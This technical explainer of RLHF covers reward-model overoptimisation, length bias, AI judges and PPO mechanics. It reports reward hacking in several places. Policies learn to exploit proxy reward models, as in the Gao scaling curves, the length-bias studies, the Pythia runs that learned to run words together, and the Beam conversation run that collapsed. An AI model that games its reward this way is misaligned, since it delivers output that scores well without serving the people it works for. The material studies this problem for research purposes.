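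They did this both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, following these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

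reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b ln d)

The number a is the early gain per unit of distance, and b is how fast that gain wears off. Both depend on the method and the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. At d = 5 the gold score is back to zero. Halving b would double both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

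Larger proxy models gave a smaller coefficient b, so the policy could improve further before the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed with proxy size. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. A larger policy gained less from training because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

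The KL penalty stopped the policy sooner, but at any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also found that PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

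Two kinds of error help explain the curves. Some responses score highly because the reward model overrates them, and choosing the highest-scoring responses favors these errors. If true quality and the model's errors vary equally, on average only half of any rise in the proxy score reflects better responses. This slows the improvement but can't by itself make quality fall. The fall probably comes from the second kind, errors on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

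When a reward model serves as the gold standard, it may share blind spots with the proxy model, and the experiment leaves out cases where labelers choose a response that only looks good. However, Dubois and colleagues also saw human preference drop once the reward passed a certain level, so the effect isn't limited to artificial judges. Avoiding a separate reward model doesn't prevent it either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences.

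Fresh comparisons do help. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same, the formula gives

gold score = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

Each round restarts the curve near its steep beginning, so running k rounds adds b × d × ln k to the final score. Gao and colleagues derived this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it, but it gives a reason to collect new comparisons as the model improves, as Meta did with Llama 2. The new rounds correct for unfamiliar responses but do not recover the gain lost to ordinary noise.

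Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes roughly ln M, moving further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. With 300,000 comparisons, ln M is only 12.6. The returns to more data also diminish quickly, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by just a quarter.

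They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The pattern also held with a third of the labels flipped at random. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and they used no human labels.

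### Length bias

Length is the best-studied example of a reward model learning the wrong thing. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three sets of preferences. They grouped responses by length, into bands of 20 tokens, and measured how much the reward rose within each band to see how much of the gain did not come from longer responses. They also ran PPO with the reward model replaced by a formula that rewarded responses only for approaching a longer target length.

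| Source of the preferences | Average tokens, SFT to PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT, learned reward | Win rate over SFT, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People comparing answers to questions (WebGPT) | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Pairs generated by a model (RLCD) | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On the human comparisons, nearly all the rise in reward came from longer answers. The length formula did about as well as the learned reward in all three cases. However, OpenAI models imitating human judges produced the win rates, and such judges may favour length themselves. Length also didn't fully explain the win rates. With the length formula, WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight SFT samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect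 that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description instead.

The length bias in the data was much weaker than in the trained policies. People preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons. But most comparisons were hard for the reward model to learn, and in the easy ones the longer answer tended to win. The model relied on that pattern, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. PPO then pushed the policy toward high-scoring answers, which tended to be long.

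Attempts to correct the bias toward longer answers had mixed results. Raising the KL penalty or subtracting a penalty for length made answers shorter but also lowered the reward, and some runs failed to learn at all. Balancing the data, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, worked well on Stack Exchange. The new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens and beat those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same change reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance.

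It is also unclear how much length bias developers should remove. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons, and sometimes ask for them. A correction that makes the score independent of length would remove this preference too. Reward models learn other shortcuts in the same way, such as favoring answers that agree with the user.

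### AI judges, rubrics and benchmarks

By 2026 many developers had replaced some or all of the human labelling with AI feedback, in which a language model judges the responses. A widely used prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench instructs the judge to write a short explanation before its verdict and to ignore the order and length of the responses. Developers can use the verdicts as comparisons for training a reward model, or use the judge itself as the reward model. A judge that reasons before scoring takes more compute because it generates text for every response, while an ordinary reward model reads the response once and outputs a number.

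Developers can create some comparisons without a judge. To teach a model to obey an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase", they can generate one response with the instruction and one without it, and mark the first as preferred. Lambert says that for narrow skills, such pairs can work better than general judgements of quality, but they contain no information about what people like.

Rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good response, give judges more guidance. They resemble the instructions that human labelers receive, and developers can revise them without collecting new comparisons. But rubrics can still mislead a judge. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) classifies the ways rubrics fail, with a separate category for errors with other causes. It proposes giving the judge a written "skill" for evaluating responses. The researchers developed this skill on 500 test cases and then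 tried it on 1,263 others.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares scoring methods on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most cases a model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models that did well on the first version of RewardBench scored about 20 points lower on this one. The best model listed, an ordinary reward model with only 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1%. Used as judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Even the best model chose correctly only 66.3% of the time when it had to check a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u.

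A reward model that scores high on a benchmark tends to be good at choosing among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions on mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other subjects. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked.

The benchmark was a much weaker guide to PPO results, where higher scores brought little benefit past a modest level. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. The worst reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version of Tülu 3, which averaged 60.3. The best PPO policy did slightly better. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among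 the top models on the first RewardBench, higher scores went with poorer results after RLHF.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed in PPO because they came from a different line of models than the policy. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often did not help the Tülu policy, although both descend from the same base model. Results also suffered when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the method behind a good reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one. Each new policy may need its own reward model, which limits how much a team can save by using somebody else's.

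## What running the policy optimisation involves

Once the reward model exists, a developer can train the policy against it. SFT uses existing text and needs only one model in memory, whereas in PPO the policy generates new text for every batch, up to four models process that text, and each update has to be kept small. This loop is a large part of RLHF's reputation for being expensive and fragile. Since 2024, developers have automated much of it and dropped some parts.

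### One step of PPO

Each step starts with a batch of prompts, and the policy generates a response to each. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced OpenAI's summarisation work using its human comparisons, took 512 prompts at a time. The reward model then scores each finished response.

Next comes the KL penalty, which PPO applies token by token:

reward at token t = −β ln [π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ)], plus r(x, y) if t is the last token

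Here π(yₜ) is the probability that the policy gives token t after the prompt and the earlier tokens, and π₀(yₜ) is the reference model's probability for it. Suppose β is 0.05, as in Huang and colleagues' runs, and the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 where the reference model gives it 0.2. The penalty for that token is 0.05 × ln 3, or about 0.055 points. These penalties add up over a whole response, which helps keep the policy from drifting into text that the reward model can't score reliably.

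Almost all the reward arrives at the last token, so the program has to work out which earlier tokens deserve it. If it credited every token equally, a good opening would take as much blame as the mistake that followed. PPO therefore trains a value model, which reads the prompt and the text so far and predicts the total reward still to come. With Vₜ for the prediction just before token t, and zero after the last token:

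δₜ = reward at token t + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The first line calculates how much a token changed the expected reward. The second adds up the changes from that token onward, giving later ones less weight, to get the token's advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a three-token response ends with a score of 0, and ignore the KL penalty. The value model's predictions drop sharply after the second token:

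| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward before the token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | −0.47 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.10 |

When λ is 0, nearly all the blame falls on the second token, which is right only if the value model's predictions are accurate. When λ is 1, the advantage is the actual outcome minus the prediction, so it depends less on the value model but varies more from sample to sample. Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.95.

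Subtracting a prediction also reduces noise. In the three-response example from the first section, responses A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the starting average was 0.7. Without a baseline, a sample of A has no effect and a sample of B pushes B up by 1. With the average as a baseline, the pushes for A, B and C are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3, so the sign of each push shows whether the sample was better than average. Lambert's textbook shows that such a baseline doesn't change the average update, only how much individual updates vary.

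The last part is the clipped update. Generating text is slow, so PPO makes several updates from each batch, and after the first one the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO tracks the change with a ratio:

ρₜ = π(yₜ) / π_old(yₜ)

objective = average of min[ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ]

π_old is the policy that generated the current batch, so it changes with every batch, while the reference model π₀ normally stays fixed throughout the run. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and π_old gave a token a probability of 0.10. The token then stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if its advantage is negative. This prevents one lucky or unlucky sample from causing a huge change, although updates from other tokens can still move the probability past the limit.

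Clipping restricts rare tokens the most. A token with probability 0.001 reaches the limit at 0.0012, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. In *Limite 1B*, a report on a small mathematics model trained with verifiable rewards, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) object that this may discourage exploration. They instead ignore a token only when its probability has already moved by more than 0.15 in the direction the update is pushing it.

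Each update also trains the value model to predict the observed rewards better. Huang and colleagues repeated the whole step for a million responses, or about 1,950 batches with four updates each.

### Memory for four models

Training a weight takes far more memory than storing it. A common setup uses 16 bytes per trained weight: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for the optimiser's two running averages. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for each weight.

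For a model with 7 billion parameters, SFT therefore needs 7 × 16 = 112 GB. If all four PPO models are this size, PPO needs 224 GB to train the policy and value models, plus 14 GB each for the frozen reference and reward models. The total is 252 GB, 2.25 times as much as SFT. With 80 GB on each graphics processor (GPU), SFT needs at least two GPUs and PPO at least four.

Neither sum includes activations, the intermediate results that training stores. PPO also needs memory for generating responses. A separate sampling program holds another 14 GB copy of the policy and stores intermediate results for every token written so far, to avoid recomputing them. In a model built like LLaMA 7B, these results take about half a megabyte per token, so 64 responses of 1,000 tokens need about 34 GB.

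Developers can reduce the total memory needed in several ways. Huang and colleagues moved the reference and reward models to the computer's ordinary memory when training at 6.9 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues paired their 175-billion-parameter policy with 6-billion-parameter value and reward models. By the same arithmetic, that takes about 3,260 GB, compared with 6,300 GB for four 175-billion-parameter models.

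### Details that can break a run

Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's results because few people outside the company had managed to. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open base models, and listed 25 details that a published formula leaves out or that are easy to miss.

Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, causes the same model to give the same text different probabilities each time. This makes the KL penalty unreliable and moves the PPO ratio away from 1 before the policy has changed, so clipping responds to random noise. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off for all three training stages.

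A separate padding token lets the SFT model learn to stop. A summary that never reaches the end-of-text token has no valid reward score, so Huang and colleagues gave it −1, which also discourages rambling. When a Reddit post was too long for the model, they removed its last paragraph instead of cutting it off mid-sentence.

Some implementation choices mattered less than they first seemed to. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation made summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, but it made no difference to the win rate among summaries of similar length. Padding a prompt on the left instead of the right changed the largest reward model's average score by only 0.0005. It is hard to know beforehand which details matter little, so anyone writing PPO from scratch has to check them all.

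The reproduction worked, and results improved with model size. Reward-model accuracy rose from 62.8% to 66.9% and then 68.9% across the three sizes. GPT-3.5 judged the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries better than human-written ones almost 80% of the time. The two larger models also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The PPO models wrote longer summaries than the SFT models, but at the largest size the PPO summaries won more often at every length.

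Huang and colleagues trained each model size four times, changing only the random seed, and two of the four runs at the smallest size failed. In those runs, the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred its summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had started running words together without spaces, as in "anditreallyhurtsme".

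These two runs had a higher total reward than the others even after the KL penalty, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have picked the worst models. At a β of 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, so the reward model must have scored the run-together text very highly. The most likely cause is a weak reward model, since the smallest one agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons.

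### Why generation takes so long

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory for each new token. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs about 4 milliseconds to read the 14 GB of a 7-billion-parameter model, and at least 4 seconds to generate a 1,000-token response. Training on the finished response takes about a tenth of a second at 40% of the chip's top speed, because every token is already known and the GPU can process them together.

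Generating many responses at once narrows the gap because a single read of the weights can serve all of them. But responses differ in length, and a program that needs the whole batch must wait for the longest one. This problem is mild for summaries limited to 53 tokens, as in Huang and colleagues' work, but severe for models that reason at length or use tools.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a very large run that used verifiable rewards to train a model for programming and other long tasks. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, and about 2% took more than an hour. About one training step in five included at least one attempt that had taken more than six hours. At its largest, the system used 8,576 GPUs for generation and 1,920 for training.

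Reflection AI handled the slow attempts by running generation and training at the same time. The trainer sends out new weights after each update, and attempts in progress continue with them, so one response may contain tokens from several versions of the policy. On average, the tokens were five versions old by the time the trainer used them. This keeps the GPUs busy but makes the data less on-policy, which reduces one of the differences between reinforcement learning and SFT.

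Prignano and colleagues found that generating responses was their main bottleneck, so they made an average of 19 updates from each batch in their first run and 9 in their second. In both runs the reward eventually collapsed as the policy moved too far from the version that had generated the responses, and they went back to earlier checkpoints. They also chose not to train on whichever responses finished first, because those tend to be short and to come from easy problems.

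### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most developers generate text with one program and train with another. Sampling engines such as vLLM and SGLang are built for speed, while training engines such as FSDP and Megatron also have to compute gradients. Even with identical weights, the two engines assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this to differences in low-level code, numerical precision and the order of additions.

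The order of additions matters because computers round the results. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. A language model does billions of additions for each token, so small differences build up.

The differences are usually tiny, but a few are large. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average gap in each batch is small but the largest can reach 1.0, which means one engine gives a token a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0. The trainer then updates the policy as if it had written text to which the trainer itself assigns almost no probability.

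One remedy is to reweight each token by

k = trainer's probability / sampler's probability

with both calculated from the weights that wrote the response. If the sampler gives a token 0.10 and the trainer gives it 0.05, the sampler draws it twice as often as it should, so the token counts half. *QaRL* (2026) keeps this weight separate from PPO's own ratio, which measures how far training has moved the policy. The correction has two weaknesses. It adjusts each token given the text before it, but does nothing about the sampler having produced that earlier text too often or too rarely. A token at 0.01 in the sampler and 0.9 in the trainer would also count 90 times, so developers usually cap such weights. Prignano and colleagues set the cap at 5.

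The other remedy is to make the two engines calculate the same thing. For Beam, Reflection AI ran the most sensitive parts of the network at 32-bit precision in both engines. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its 256 small sub-networks, and a rounding difference can change which ones it uses. The sampler therefore recorded which sub-networks it used for each token, and the trainer used the same ones. The sampler also excluded very unlikely tokens, so the trainer excluded the same tokens before calculating probabilities. *QaRL* addresses samplers that use low-precision weights for speed, and reproduces their rounding in the trainer.

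After these changes, the KL divergence between Beam's sampler and trainer was 0.000087 per token with fresh weights. In normal operation, when the data was older, the median was 0.00022. For Reflection AI, the age of the data had become a larger source of mismatch between sampler and trainer than the engines. Its run used verifiable rewards, but RLHF with the same engines has the same problem because the mismatch arises before the response is scored.

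### What the software frameworks handle

Developers no longer have to write most of this code. OpenRLHF and verl, two widely used open-source frameworks, start from a policy, a set of prompts and a source of reward, which can be a reward model or an automatic check. They distribute the models across GPUs, run the sampler, collect the probabilities used in the loss and copy new weights to the sampler after training. Both include PPO and several simpler algorithms, so switching algorithms mostly means changing settings.

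OpenRLHF combines existing tools: Ray to assign work to machines, vLLM to generate text and DeepSpeed to train. It can give each model its own GPUs or have several models take turns on the same ones. The verl framework, from ByteDance, lets a developer write the algorithm as one ordinary program and handles spreading the work across machines. It also rearranges the policy's weights across GPUs between training and generation, because each works best with a different arrangement.

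At the largest scale, companies still build much of this themselves. Reflection AI's Beam has 501 billion parameters, which take up about a terabyte at 16-bit precision, and the company wrote a system to copy new weights directly from the trainer's memory after every update. Some of the company's jobs ran out of memory even on text within the length limit, because unusual or repetitive output sent too many tokens to the same few experts.

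### Removing the value model

The value model is the most expensive part of PPO that developers can do without. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that PPO's protections were designed for policies that start from random behaviour, whereas RLHF starts from a capable SFT model. They returned to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, and treated the whole response as one action. Their preferred version draws K responses to each prompt and compares each one with the others:

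advantage = reward − average reward of the other K − 1 responses

This method removes the value model, the per-token advantages and the clipping. It did better than PPO in the paper's tests, which used reward models trained on preference data.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also compares responses to the same prompt but keeps PPO's clipping:

advantage = (reward − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

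Suppose four responses score 0, 1, 1 and 2. The leave-one-out method gives advantages of −1.33, 0, 0 and 1.33, and GRPO gives −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If the scores are 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.1, the leave-one-out advantages shrink to a tenth, but GRPO's stay the same because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. This division is risky with a reward model, because a gap of 0.1 may be just the model's error. Prignano and colleagues left it out, as some other developers do.

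Verifiable rewards have a different weakness under GRPO. If the responses to a prompt are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Prignano and colleagues discarded such groups, which wastes the compute used to generate them.

The baseline separates these methods from SFT on good samples. Prignano and colleagues prove that if a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, REINFORCE without a baseline updates the policy in the same direction as SFT on the policy's own correct answers. Wrong answers then have no effect. A baseline gives them a negative advantage, so training makes them less likely.

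Using 16 bytes for each trained parameter and 2 for each frozen one, a 7-billion-parameter model needs:

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 252 GB |
| GRPO or leave-one-out REINFORCE, with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward | 140 GB |
| GRPO with an automatic check and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB |

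The setup in the last row is common in work on reasoning, where Lambert notes that many developers have turned off the KL penalty. Turning it off is riskier with a reward model, because the policy can drift into text that the reward model scores very inaccurately.

The drawback of dropping the value model is that every token in a response gets the same advantage. In the three-token example above, a group average of 0.5 would give all three tokens −0.5, including the first, which had raised the expected reward. Prignano and colleagues expected this to matter more as responses grow longer and the policy improves, because a failure may then come from only a few decisions.

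Two of the paper's three runs used group averages, and the third went back to a value model. The value model needed 501 updates of its own before the policy could start training. The policy then improved within 59 updates, from 91.4% to 94.0% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and from 43.4% to 50.8% on a harder set of problems. The paper attributes this partly to further SFT just before the run. There was no version of the run without the value model, so the value model's own contribution is unclear.

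### How much computing it takes

InstructGPT remains one of the few RLHF projects with published figures for every stage. Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations per second for a day. SFT of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. PPO therefore used about 12 times as much computing as SFT, but only 1.6% as much as pretraining.

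Recent large runs mostly use verifiable rewards, so they show how much compute reinforcement learning can use but don't establish how much RLHF needs. According to Lambert, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, which used mostly verifiable rewards, took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3.1 Think 32B with verifiable rewards for four weeks on 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU-hours. Reflection AI's reinforcement learning used 10,500 newer GPUs over four weeks. If all of them ran throughout, they used about 7 million GPU-hours, nearly 50 times as many as DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning.

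Chat models trained on human preferences need far less computing, because their responses are shorter and reward models stop being reliable after a certain amount of training. Stiennon and colleagues' larger summarisation model needed about 320 GPU-days (7,700 GPU-hours) in 2020. For a run of that size, the human comparisons may well cost more than the computing. At a typical rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the computing would cost about $15,000, while Lambert puts even a small labelling contract at $500,000.

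Memory use and programming effort are therefore much weaker reasons to avoid RLHF than they were in 2022. Without a value model, RLHF needs 140 GB of memory, compared with 112 GB for SFT, and free software handles the rest of the loop. Generation is still slow, and it gets slower as developers train models to write longer responses.

The need for supervision has eased least. Besides its programming run, Reflection AI trained a separate version of Beam for conversation, using a reward model. On the first attempt, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. The second attempt stopped improving early. The third, which used a length penalty to offset the reward model's bias towards long answers, kept improving to the end.

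## Whether training on the model's own responses explains the gains

Much of the computation in RLHF goes to generating new responses from the policy for a reward model to score. No person judges those responses. The reward model was trained on a fixed set of people's comparisons, and DPO can fit a policy to the same comparisons directly. Under the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information about its source, so the reward model holds no more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did, and sampling from the policy adds none. Yet online methods, which train on responses the policy has recently generated, usually do better than offline methods, which train on a fixed set. Researchers agree much more about this result than about its cause.

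### SFT as a policy gradient

SFT and reinforcement learning are closer mathematically than they are in practice. A basic reinforcement learning step samples a response y and moves the policy by the reward times ∇ ln π(y | x), the direction in which that response's log-probability rises fastest. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, show that the SFT step for a demonstration y* has the same form:

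∇ ln π(y* | x) = average, over y sampled from π, of [1(y = y*) / π(y | x)] × ∇ ln π(y | x)

Here 1(y = y*) is a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. Dividing by π(y | x) gives rare responses more weight. In the three-response example from the first section, C starts with a probability of 0.20. If C is the demonstration, one sample in five gets the reward and has a weight of five, which averages to one full step toward C. SFT takes the same step directly from the demonstration, without sampling. SFT is therefore a special case of policy gradient training, with a reward that gives no credit for a good answer in different words.

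Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's weaker results on new problems to the 1/π weight. To cancel it, they multiply each token's loss by the token's current probability, a method they call dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). In the three-token demonstration from the first section, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. SFT pushes up each token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the pushes are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. DFT changes them to 0.25, 0.16 and 0.16, so the least likely token no longer gets the largest push.

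The researchers fine-tuned several models on 100,000 worked maths solutions and averaged their accuracy over five tests:

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

DFT used no reward model and none of the model's own responses. Some of the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning may therefore come from how much weight a loss gives to unlikely tokens. The 1/π argument is less convincing, because the large weight on a rare response is, on average, exactly cancelled by how rarely the model produces it. A simpler explanation is that DFT mostly avoids changing the model where a demonstration contains tokens the model gives low probability. That should suit a model already trained in the subject, and DFT's lead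 over SFT was largest for the models specialised in mathematics. It should work badly for teaching new facts, because the unlikely tokens are the ones the model has to learn.

### Whether errors compound

The classic argument for training on a model's own output is that errors compound, as described in the first section. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that an imitator's shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a model picks a wrong token once in 10,000 times when continuing a demonstrator's text, and then writes 1,000 tokens of its own. It will write 0.1 wrong tokens on average if it recovers at once from any mistake, but about 48 if the first mistake makes every later token wrong.

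The usual remedy was online imitation learning, in which the learner acts and an expert shows what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. In tasks where one bad action does limited damage, error then grows linearly with the length of the task instead of quadratically.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that imitation from fixed demonstrations can avoid the growth too, provided that it uses the logarithmic loss, as SFT does. That loss adds up to minus the log-probability of the whole response, so training fits the distribution of complete responses and not just of separate tokens. Their guarantee is

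distance² ≤ 2 ln(N / δ) / n

where the distance (Hellinger distance) is between the learner's and the expert's distributions over complete responses, N is the number of models the learner could choose from, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Length appears nowhere in it. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the learner's average reward falls short of the expert's by no more than this distance. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse. A simplified test with language models gave a similar but less clear result.

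The guarantee requires that one of the available models match the expert exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when none does, as when a small model copies a much stronger one. They constructed cases where some available model comes close to the expert, but minimizing the log loss selects a model whose squared distance from the expert grows in proportion to response length. They also proved that no objective that sums losses on single tokens, including those used in online imitation, can avoid this growth in general. Another estimator avoids it in theory, but is impractical to compute.

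Compounding errors are thus a better reason to worry about SFT when the model is weak or the responses are long. They explain less well why online training helps with comparisons. A language model can't take back a token, so practicing on its own mistakes helps only if it learns to correct them in later text. Reasoning models can do this, as the *s1* experiments with the word "Wait" showed, but a 50-token summary leaves little room for it.

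### Why the detour should make no difference

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that reinforcement learning and direct fitting to comparisons produce the same policy under an assumption about reward models. A policy can serve as a reward model if it scores each response by the sum of its token log-probabilities. The theorem assumes that ordinary reward models can express exactly the same set of scoring functions as policies used this way. Fitting either kind to the same comparisons then selects the same function, and reinforcement learning turns that function back into the policy that direct fitting had already found.

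With a KL penalty, RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy, as the derivation of DPO suggested. This holds no matter how few comparisons there are or how poorly they cover the possible responses. It assumes that every training stage reaches its exact optimum and that the model can represent the best policy.

Swamy and colleagues also showed that a model's own responses add nothing to SFT unless something distinguishes the good ones from the bad. One method, SPIN, treats each demonstration as the preferred response and a sample from the model as the rejected one. In its simplest form, SPIN has the same average update as SFT. The probabilities of all responses add up to one, so the updates from the model's own samples cancel out on average.

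### A controlled test on summaries

To test whether the theorem held in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Earlier studies had often compared DPO with PPO, which changes the algorithm as well as the data, so Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss and the same settings throughout. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and learned from the same comparisons.

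For the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. GPT-4o compared the final summaries on 600 posts, and the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds.

Online training beat offline DPO by a fairly steady 10 to 12 points of win rate in runs that varied the number of human comparisons. Both started from the SFT model and took the same number of training steps. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human judgements. The way GPT-4o judges responses can't explain all of these gains, because the extra round also improved the policy's score on the mathematical objective that both methods are meant to optimise.

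The training was only partly online, because the researchers sampled all the responses before the round began and did not refresh them as the policy changed. Even this single round, which is close to one round of iterative DPO, was enough to produce the gap.

### Explanations that fell short

One explanation is that DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model where the comparisons cover few of the possible responses. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but they cite studies in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap. Their own runs also used the same regularisation for both methods.

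Another explanation is that online data makes the optimisation easier. Swamy and colleagues attribute this view to a 2024 comparison of DPO and PPO by Xu and colleagues, who argued that offline training has additional poor solutions to escape. The Pythia runs all used the same optimiser, so it is hard to see why one set of pairs would be easier to optimise than another. Perhaps more samples make a good policy easier to find even when they contain no new information, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier. Swamy and colleagues tested this by nearly tripling the number of posts used in online training, but the win rate hardly rose.

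Reward models might also benefit from learning on a wider range of responses than a policy can use. To test this, the researchers built a narrow dataset that contained only summaries from the SFT model, judged by GPT-4o instead of people. Online training still improved the policy that had been through offline DPO, but online training from the SFT model now only matched offline DPO. This second result fits the view that on-policy data matters, because the first-round gap disappeared once the offline comparisons also came from the model being trained. That inference is uncertain, however, because the labeller also changed.

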